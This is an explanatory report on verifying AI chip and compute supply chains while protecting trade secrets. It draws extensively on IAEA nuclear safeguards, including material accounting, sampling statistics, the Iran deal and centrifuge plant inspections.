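# Verifying advanced chip and compute supply chains without exposing proprietary information

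## What is to be verified, and what must stay secret

Verification means using evidence to check whether a declaration is true or a promise has been kept. International inspectors have done this for decades with nuclear fuel, enrichment plants and chemical factories. Governments and researchers now want to apply it to the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI): the specialised processors, the factories that make them, the data centres that house them, and the resulting AI models. The United States wants to know whether chips it allows abroad end up in China. Some researchers also hope that the two countries will one day agree on rules for AI development, but such rules would have little effect if neither country could detect the other's violations. In both cases, the most useful things to check tend to be trade secrets or state secrets.

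The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists a wide range of things that could be verified, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, and the size and speed of the computing resources in use. It adds that the checks must not compromise the security of the AI system or its owner's proprietary information. The brief also notes that developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. This is one reason most schemes check what surrounds a model, such as hardware, records and procedures.

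### Declarations, and two ways for one to fail

The prover is the party whose conduct is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A declaration is the prover's formal statement of what it holds, makes or runs.

A traveller writes on a customs form that her suitcase holds two bottles of whisky. She is the prover, the customs officer is the verifier, and the form is the declaration. If the officer opens the suitcase and finds the two bottles, the declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true. If she also has a third bottle in her coat, the declaration is not complete, and the officer can't discover this by examining the two declared bottles.

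Completeness is harder to verify than correctness. To test correctness, a verifier needs access only to the things on the list, but to test completeness, it has to look in places where the prover says there is nothing. A company can walk inspectors through its data centre but has no way to show them that it doesn't have a second one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) counts this uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the field's main challenges.

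The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, handles the problem partly by comparing what a state reports with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news and trade data. A false declaration therefore has to pass several independent checks. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The counterpart to the nuclear inventory is a confidential hardware report, in which a data centre's operator lists its chips, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to demand it.

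A declaration can also concern behaviour. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives as examples the claims that certain machines are running a specific model that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. An inspector could learn almost nothing about either claim by looking at the machines.

### From chip design to trained weights

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The chip performs many thousands of arithmetic operations at a time. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from the processors that draw images in video games. Nvidia, in California, designs the largest share of them. AMD sells a rival line, Google designs its own, and Huawei is the main designer in China.

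Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. China's leading chip manufacturer is SMIC. TSMC uses machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan to build the circuits on wafers, which are silicon discs 30 centimetres across. A wafer has room for about sixty of the largest AI chips. Some come out defective, and the share that work is called the yield.

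AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough that the processor doesn't have to wait for it. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and set right beside the processor, with over a thousand data lines running from each stack. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Packaging mounts the processor and memory stacks on a shared base as one component. TSMC also does much of this work, and ASE and Amkor do some of the rest.

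Firms such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the packages into servers, often eight to a machine. A large data centre links tens of thousands of AI chips or more through a fast internal network so they can work on a single job. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run many of these sites, alongside younger companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs. Their cloud customers include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which use far more computing power than they own.

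Those customers produce files that hold the weights of AI models. Weights are the adjustable numbers in a model's calculations, and a model often has hundreds of billions of them. In training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference uses the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. The same chips can do both jobs, so a verifier cannot tell from a chip count which one is under way. Anyone who copies the weights gets the product of the training without paying for it.

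The chain therefore starts with heavy, expensive objects from a handful of factories and ends with something that fits on a few disks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for monitoring computing power on this difference: chips are physical, countable and concentrated in few hands, and large clusters of them are hard to hide, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

| Stage | What a verifier wants to know | What the owner hides |
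|---|---|---|
| Chip design | What the chip can do, and whether it has hidden functions | Circuit layouts, future products |
| Wafer | How many AI chips the factory makes, and for whom | Yields, process recipes, customers' orders |
| Memory | How many HBM stacks leave the plant, and where they go | Yields, stacking methods, prices |
| Packaging | How many finished chips exist, with their serial numbers | Yields, capacity promised to each customer |
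| Server | Which chips went into which machine, and who received it | Customer lists, board designs |
| Data centre | How many chips are on site, and whether they train or serve models | Network layout, security arrangements |
| Cloud customer | Who is really renting, and how much | Customer lists, contracts, customers' code and data |
| Trained weights | Which model this is, how it was trained, which tests it passed | Weights, training code, training data |

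### Why the check and the theft can need the same number

Suppose a verifier wants to be sure that no AI chips leave a factory off the books. The obvious method is to count wafers going in and working chips coming out. The two are related by

chips out = wafers in × chips per wafer × yield.

In a hypothetical example, a verifier who knows that 1,000 wafers with 60 chips each produced 42,000 working chips can calculate that the yield is 70%, which is one of the numbers a chip manufacturer guards most closely. The verifier can't simply agree to ignore the yield. If only 39,000 chips appear the next month from the same number of wafers, 3,000 may have been stolen or the yield may have fallen to 65%, and somebody has to know the true yield to tell which.

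The central difficulty is that an instrument that gathers enough data to catch a cheat may also gather enough to expose an honest owner's secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and thinks it is most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity reveal something more sensitive. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), states worry that other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies worry that competitors will obtain the insights that give them their advantage. Both fears can arise from one disclosure, such as a list of data-centre sites and their capacities, which a competitor could use to learn about a company's plans and a hostile military could use to choose targets.

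The verifier may also have secrets. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons can contain such knowledge, as Harack points out, and a prover who sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass the test while defeating its purpose. In checks of this kind, each side has to keep some information hidden from the other.

Two cryptographic tools appear in most proposals for getting round the difficulty, and both do less than newcomers tend to expect. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, any change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A developer could hand over the hash of its weights today, keep the weights secret, and show a year later that a file opened under controlled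 conditions is the same one. A hash used this way is called a commitment, and it hides its contents only if outsiders cannot guess them. If a server maker published the hash of each customer's name, a rival could hash the names of all plausible customers and look for matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing.

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A chip with a private key sealed inside it could sign a statement of its own identity. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, and it can't reveal a chip or a file that the prover never mentioned.

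### A seller's government, and two rivals

How much any of this matters depends on who is checking whom. In export control, the verifier is the government of the country that sells the chips, acting through an agency such as the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and the provers are foreign buyers. The verifier has strong leverage because it can block the next shipment and press the chipmaker to build checks into the product. Its questions are fairly narrow: whether the chip is still where the buyer said it would be, and who is using it. Most of the secrets at risk are commercial.

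When rival states verify each other, each is both prover and verifier, and neither can give the other orders. Each also has intelligence services with strong reasons to exploit inspections and defeat the other side's instruments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that equipment used between rivals would have to detect and respond to tampering, and that several parties would have to audit it for hidden access. A location check that satisfies the US government may give the Chinese government no assurance if an American company runs it for an American agency.

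Location checks on exported chips are becoming more common. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that GPU cloud providers outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, which confirms the identity and location of its processors for American audits. The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*, and Nvidia also inspects sites in person after delivery. That is a small share of the millions of such processors Nvidia sells, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track advanced processors, was still before Congress on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing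 legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The Commerce Department also acted on 16 November against Chinese firms' use of rented chips in overseas data centres, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

The AI talks between the United States and China date back to the May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The first session had just taken place when Roytburg (2026) wrote about it in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* on 24 September. Within days, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the U.S. text uses "super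 intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The passages that set up the dialogue do not mention verification. Trump said of sharing, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Even the incident channel needs some of the mechanisms that verification requires. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

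Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" that day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report no details of them. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be hard to monitor in any case, because counting chips cannot show whether an officer weighed a decision or only pressed a button. Public reporting leaves unclear whether the dialogue held the session planned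 for November. As of early December 2026, the two countries had announced no agreed system for verifying AI.

Academics from both countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published the paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and ten colleagues (2026). The paper starts from the need to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, the approaches differ in what the verifier has to trust. Suppose the claim is that a training run stayed under an agreed amount of computing. With oversight, auditors with access to the site and its records would vouch for the claim. With proof, the developer would supply mathematical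 evidence that the verifier could check for itself. With infrastructure, the chips, meters or buildings would produce the record as the work went on. The routes listed by the UN Scientific Advisory Board (human audits, software audit trails, hardware mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers) fit fairly well under these headings.

Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. It describes six ways to oversee AI development confidentially, many of which had not yet been built or stress-tested. The experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief disagreed widely about verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of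 dollars, and the pessimists thought it impossible.

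## Watching a few chosen points in the nuclear fuel cycle

Checking and secrecy first came into conflict on an industrial scale with nuclear fuel. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and only about 0.7% is uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction. Mills extract a uranium concentrate from ore, chemical plants convert the concentrate into a gas, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually to between 3% and 5% for power reactors. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. Reprocessing plants dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium, which other factories can press into new fuel. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a civilian nuclear industry can come within a few steps of making one.

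### Why industry feared the inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, lets the states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. All other members promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work. At the time, West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with American and British ones, and the treaty would require inspectors in their plants but not in their competitors' plants.

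*IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, a 1988 review by von Baeckmann, an adviser to the head of the agency's inspection department, describes complaints from several industrial states. They expected inspection to cost their firms money and increase the risk of industrial espionage, and they worried about the confidentiality of their contracts. Even an inspector who is not a spy learns a fuel factory's throughput, losses and choice of equipment by visiting every month, and he may later go home to a country whose firms compete with the factory's owner.

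On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised to admit IAEA inspectors to all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers helped win acceptance for the treaty, but they never equalised the inspection burden. Von Baeckmann puts inspections in 1986 at about 900 inspector-days in nuclear-weapon states and about 7,400 everywhere else. The agency did favour inspecting plants that were sensitive for international competition, which partly met the original complaint.

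Wolf Häfele, the physicist who led the fast breeder reactor project at the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, and his colleagues proposed that inspectors track the nuclear material and leave the rest of the plant alone. Any plutonium or uranium that enters a plant must either leave as product or waste or still be inside. If instruments measure the flow at a few points where it is easy to measure, inspectors have much less reason to look at the machines in between.

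West Germany pressed this idea in the treaty negotiations, and it appears in the preamble, where the parties express support for research into safeguarding the flow of nuclear material with instruments at "certain strategic points". But the preamble does not create an inspection procedure, and the treaty left the details to agreements between each state and the IAEA.

The agency's Board of Governors set up a committee in April 1970 to write a model for those agreements. Ungerer represented West Germany in Vienna. In *Safeguards*, a collection of negotiators' recollections from 1971, he writes that the states with large nuclear industries had signed the treaty but would not ratify it without a satisfactory inspection system. He thought the committee's 82 sessions had dispelled most of these states' fears, and that the rest would go once the nuclear-weapon states accepted inspection too.

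Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, wanted to divide the fuel cycle into blocks so that inspectors could leave the normal work and proprietary information inside each block alone. He also argued that inspection should rely heavily on statistics and on each country's own accounts. It was meant to deter cheating by making detection likely, and he didn't want it to become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

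### What the model agreement lets inspectors see

The Board approved the model in 1971, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). The published text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), but almost everyone uses its document number, INFCIRC/153. These are the paragraphs that matter most for secrecy:

| Paragraph | Provision |
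|---|---|
| 5 | The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may pass inspection details only to its Board and to staff who need them |
| 6 | Inspection should use instruments at strategic points, random sampling, and a concentration of effort on material close to weapons use |
| 8 | The agency may ask only for the minimum of information, and must be ready to read especially sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking them away |
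| 9 and 85 | The state must consent to each inspector |
| 46(b)(iv) | The state may ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step |
| 76(c) | Routine inspections give access only to the strategic points and the records |
| 84 | The agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them at random |

Paragraph 116 defines a strategic point as a location chosen while examining a plant's design. The strategic points must together yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for inspection under normal conditions. A meter on the pipe entering a plant, for example, may be useless alone but sufficient when combined with a meter on the exit and a seal on the emergency hatch.

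The reference to normal conditions matters because a hidden pipe that bypasses a meter would make the whole set insufficient. The state must therefore describe the plant's capacity, layout and flow of material before any nuclear material arrives (paragraphs 42 and 43), so that inspectors can later work with limited access. It must also report relevant modifications in advance (45), and inspectors may visit to compare the building with the drawings (48).

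The special accounting area in paragraph 46 comes closest to Häfele's idea. If a fuel manufacturer has a secret method of pressing and baking pellets, inspectors can draw a boundary around the room where it is used and weigh the powder that enters and the pellets and scrap that leave, without seeing the press. This keeps the method secret but reveals how much powder becomes scrap, which a competitor might also want to know. Chip factories face the same problem with yield.

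Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to keep confidential any sensitive information that inspectors still see. This protection is legal and organisational, and doesn't stop the information from reaching the inspectors. That can work when the verifier is an international body whose staff both sides tolerate. It would be less reassuring to a Chinese data-centre operator facing American inspectors, or to an American operator facing Chinese ones.

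### How to balance the books of a factory

Suppose a factory makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder. Inspectors and the state start by dividing the factory into material balance areas, perhaps the powder store, the process hall and the store for finished fuel. Paragraph 110 requires that everything crossing an area's boundary can be measured and that the stock inside can be determined. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but they require more measurements and reveal more about the process.

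The next step is to choose the key measurement points, which include the entrances, exits and stores where the material is in a form that instruments can measure. For example, a sealed can of powder at a doorway is easier to measure than powder in the middle of a mixing machine.

The factory then records the weight and composition of every batch and any movement between areas, and keeps the records for at least five years. The state reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. Under paragraphs 7 and 31, the agency checks the state's accounting system rather than running a parallel one, which reduces both cost and contact between inspectors and plant.

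Inspectors check the books with their own measurements. They can weigh a container, measure the radiation coming through its wall, or send a small sample to a laboratory. They may also take duplicates of the factory's samples and watch it calibrate its scales. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating everything on hand, and the inspectors verify it.

The books now predict one stock and the inventory gives another. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. In the notation of the 2022 glossary of safeguards terms published by the IAEA,

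MUF = PB + X − Y − PE,

where PB is the opening stock, X the receipts and other increases, Y the shipments and other decreases, and PE the closing stock. In a hypothetical year, a process hall starts with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 690 kg. It should have 130 kg left. If the inventory finds 127 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

Those 3 kg mean different things in different kinds of plant. In an area that handles only separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In an area that handles powder or liquid, some discrepancy is expected, according to the glossary, because no scale is perfect and dust sticks to equipment. Finished AI chips with serial numbers are items in this sense. Wafers whose yield the verifier doesn't know are more like powder, although the uncertainty comes from the yield rather than from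 weighing.

Inspectors can't remeasure everything on every visit, so they also use seals and cameras. After measuring a can, they close it with a numbered seal that shows whether it has been opened. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. Cameras do a similar job for doors, cranes and storage pools. This unbroken evidence is called continuity of knowledge, and paragraph 79 limits the intensity of routine inspections to what is needed to maintain it.

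The system grew large within two decades. *IAEA safeguards*, a history by Grumm, a former head of the inspection department, reports that the agency carried out 2,050 inspections in 1986. That year it had more than 325 automatic photo and television systems in the field, and its staff checked over 10,000 seals at headquarters. Its inspectors, about 190 in all, covered 485 nuclear facilities and 414 smaller locations, and they could not have done so if every visit had required measuring the entire stock.

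### Eight kilograms in eight tonnes

The IAEA judges how serious a discrepancy is against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. Its glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert |
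|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same ranges |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Because of these times, the agency aims to detect losses quickly. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, its traditional goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

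Missing plutonium is very hard to detect by measurement at a large reprocessing plant. Suppose the plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a total measurement error of 1%, the figure the IAEA glossary gives as the expected standard deviation for plutonium reprocessing. The uncertainty in the annual balance is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could remove one significant quantity, enough for a bomb, and the loss would be only a tenth of that uncertainty.

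The consequences are worse than a comparison of 8 kg with 80 kg suggests. If nobody steals anything, measurement errors scatter the MUF around zero with a standard deviation of 80 kg. Inspectors who will accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But a thief who takes exactly 132 kg still has an even chance of escaping, because the errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. To catch the thief 95% of the time, the theft has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations. The total is

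3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg,

or about 33 significant quantities. If the thief takes only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to roughly 6%. On this test alone, the inspectors might as well not have looked.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group critical of civilian plutonium use. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) retells it. Miller calculated a detection threshold of 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. The same formula gives that result for a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium.

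The agency knew about the problem and had already adopted a weaker working standard, which used the same factor of 3.29 but was based on what accounting at a given plant could realistically detect. The revised inspection criteria of 1991 omitted that standard. Lyman notes that some people saw its removal as an attempt to raise standards, but suspects it may also have hidden an embarrassing number.

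One answer is to close the balance more often. In near-real-time accounting, the operator makes detailed records of stocks and flows available to the IAEA almost as soon as they change. If, for illustration, the 1% error applies only to the material flowing through the plant, each monthly balance covers about 667 kg and has an uncertainty of 6.7 kg. The loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability then falls from 263 kg to about 22 kg. With weekly balances, it is about 5 kg, which is less than one significant quantity.

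Weekly balances work best against a sudden theft. The IAEA glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which small removals add up over time. A state that takes 160 grams a week reaches 8 kg within a year, and no single weekly balance will show it. Adding the weeks together helps if the errors are random, since they partly cancel. But a scale that always reads 1% high produces the same error every week, and after a year the uncertainty is back at 80 kg. A plant also can't stop and empty its tanks every week, so the operator has to estimate some of the plutonium still inside them.

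Inspectors can also use seals, cameras and radiation detectors to watch the walls, pipes and doors through which plutonium could leave a reprocessing plant, without measuring the whole stock. INFCIRC/153 calls accounting the measure of fundamental importance and describes containment and surveillance as complementary. At a very large plant, inspectors have to rely heavily on these complementary measures, because accounting can't exclude the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. However, the measures protect only against removal by known routes, and a camera that records no suspicious movement can't confirm that the tanks hold 8 tonnes.

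In one of Lyman's examples, a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the inside of the sealed work chambers, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The instrument that measured the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so even an honest operator could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million on removing and cleaning old chambers and installing new ones, and by November 1996 had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

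The leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain is a harder case for near-real-time accounting. In 2001 the plant's operator and officials from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, had said that such a system was fully operational there. In 2005 the public learned that a broken feed pipe had spilled 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, over many months. The plant's safeguards department found the first sign of trouble after several safety indicators had failed, but by then the leak had been going on for about eight months. The operator then said that the accounting system had never been designed to track material on that timescale. The plutonium was still inside the plant, and nobody was trying to hide the loss, as a thief would have.

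I would not conclude from these cases that nuclear accounting fails everywhere.

They all come from plants that process plutonium as powder or liquid. Most nuclear sites hold countable objects such as fuel assemblies, so inspectors there must instead work out how many they need to check.

### How many cans to open

The MUF formula relies on the operator's own figures, so a dishonest operator can hide missing material by falsifying them. It might declare that a can of sand holds 2 kg of plutonium. Inspectors look for false declarations by checking a random sample of items.

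Let a store contain N items, of which d are false, and let inspectors examine n items chosen at random. The false items go undetected only if all of them fall outside the sample. For one false item, the chance of this is (N − n)/N. If it does fall outside, N − 1 places remain, of which N − n − 1 are outside the sample, so the chance for another false item is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Carrying on through all d of them gives

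chance of catching at least one = 1 − [(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)].

When d is small compared with the store, this is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^d.

When a few false items are enough to matter, inspectors who sample at random have to check a large share of the items to be likely to find one. In a store of 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, an operator who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans. Inspectors who check 100 cans have a 34% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking 500 raises the chance to 94%, and reaching 95% takes 527 cans, more than half the store.

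The operator could instead remove 80 grams from each of 100 cans. Inspectors would then need to examine only 29 cans for a 95% chance of picking an altered one. But each altered can would be only 4% short, and a quick radiation measurement may miss that. Inspectors therefore combine many rough checks to find empty cans with a few precise ones to find small shortfalls.

The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample or rearrange the store after the inspectors have chosen. The IAEA glossary lists borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection as a concealment method. Unannounced visits and seals on the cans that inspectors have yet to open make this harder.

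### From uranium ore to centrifuge rotors in Iran

INFCIRC/153 leaves the beginning of the chain largely unmonitored. Paragraph 33 exempts mining and ore processing, and the ordinary accounting rules do not cover workshops that make enrichment machines, because those workshops handle no nuclear material. Iran's agreement, as published by the IAEA, repeats the model's strategic-points principle in Article 6(a). A state under such an agreement could still try to enrich unreported uranium in unreported machines at a secret site. Iraq's hidden programme, exposed in 1991, had already shown that this danger was real.

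The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action between Iran and six other powers added checks earlier in the fuel cycle. Iran agreed to let the IAEA monitor all the uranium ore concentrate it produced or imported for 25 years, to confirm that the material reached the declared conversion plant at Esfahan. Inspectors continued to account for the uranium after conversion. At the Natanz enrichment plant, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235 for 15 years, and the IAEA could use instruments that measured the enrichment level of the gas as it flowed past.

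The agreement also required the IAEA to monitor Iran's production and stocks of two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows, for 20 years. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed inside a thin tube called the rotor, and some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Both parts are difficult to make. The IAEA didn't need to track every motor and bearing, because a centrifuge can't enrich uranium without a rotor. Spare centrifuges went into storage under continuous monitoring.

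These points reinforced one another. A secret enrichment plant would need uranium from outside the monitored supply and rotors from outside the monitored workshops. Suppose, for illustration, that acquiring each had a 30% chance of escaping notice. If those chances were independent, both acquisitions would escape notice only 9% of the time. They might not be independent, since one smuggling network could supply both. Even so, monitoring a few well-chosen points could constrain a site that inspectors had never found.

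The arrangement lasted about five years. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement's additional monitoring measures. The cameras continued recording under a temporary understanding, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment installed for the agreement. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

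The reason is the balance equation. If inspectors return to a rotor workshop after several years, they can count the rotors that Iran shows them, which gives the closing stock, and they have an old figure for the opening stock. But they have no independent record of what the workshop made in between, so they can't calculate how many rotors there should be. Iran can supply its own production records, which may be accurate, but the cameras were there so that the agency wouldn't have to take those records on trust.

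The IAEA regularly inspected Iran's declared nuclear material until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the attacks. That uranium contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Some inspections resumed later in the year, but not at the bombed enrichment sites. UN sanctions returned in September, and Iran declared the 2015 agreement over in October. In November, the IAEA reported that it had also lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium stocks at the affected sites.

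In principle, this loss is easier to repair than the gap in the rotor records. The agency has a recent figure for the uranium, and if Iran presented the containers, inspectors could weigh them, sample the contents and compare the total with the last verified stock. But bombing can bury or scatter uranium, so Iran could blame the bombing for a shortfall, and that explanation may be true. Inspectors would then have to dig through the damaged sites to find out how much of the missing material was still there.

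## Letting inspectors in without showing them the process

Inspectors who are limited to strategic points can check only what enters and leaves a process, which isn't enough when a violation could happen entirely inside it. In that case inspectors have to go in, and the owner's secrets need a different kind of protection.

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that keep unrelated secrets out of view. The strategic-point method limits where inspectors take measurements, while managed access limits what they may see. In the fuel factory with the secret pellet press, an inspector at a strategic point weighs the powder at the door, while one with managed access walks past the press after the owner has covered it with a sheet. The term entered treaties in the 1990s, but inspectors had worked in much the same way in gas-centrifuge plants since the early 1980s.

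### Why the cascade hall couldn't stay shut

A centrifuge plant feeds uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed, through thousands of spinning machines. Each machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. The building that holds the cascades is called the cascade hall.

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) classes centrifuge rotors, bearings, housings and scoops (the small tubes that draw off the gas) as highly sensitive. Enrichment companies compete on how much work a machine does for its price. The designs could also spread. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the British, German and Dutch enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme. An inspector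 who learned how the machines worked could therefore contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, which the inspections are meant to prevent.

The same gas centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) models a cascade that enriches natural uranium from 0.71% to about 5%. If the operator feeds that product into a second cascade of the same design, it enriches the uranium to 33.6%, and a third brings it to 94%, which is weapons-grade. The operator has to change the pipes between the cascades but doesn't need new centrifuges.

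The early steps also take most of the effort, which the industry measures in tonnes of separative work. A plant that has made ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to about 5%, has already done about three quarters of the work of reaching weapons grade. In an idealised calculation by Goldston and colleagues, producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5 tonnes of separative work starting from natural uranium, but only 1.2 tonnes starting from 5% material.

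Measuring the cylinders outside the hall can't rule this out. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) puts the uncertainty in the annual uranium-235 balance at 79 kg for a plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of separative work a year. An operator could remove 75 kg, or three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, and shift the balance by less than one standard deviation.

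Perfect scales would not solve the problem either. The operator could carry undeclared uranium into the hall, enrich it there and carry it out again, and the declared cylinders would still balance. Meters on the pipes outside would show a drop in flow if the operator took machines away from normal production, but Goldston and colleagues point out that the operator could explain the drop by reporting that part of the plant was down for maintenance.

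### Two hours to open the door

According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), governments and inspectorates argued for more than a decade about how to inspect centrifuge enrichment plants, mainly over access to sensitive areas. The project ran from November 1980 to March 1983 and had six parties: the United States, Japan, Australia, the IAEA, Euratom and the three Urenco governments (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), counted as one. The Urenco governments often disagreed, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

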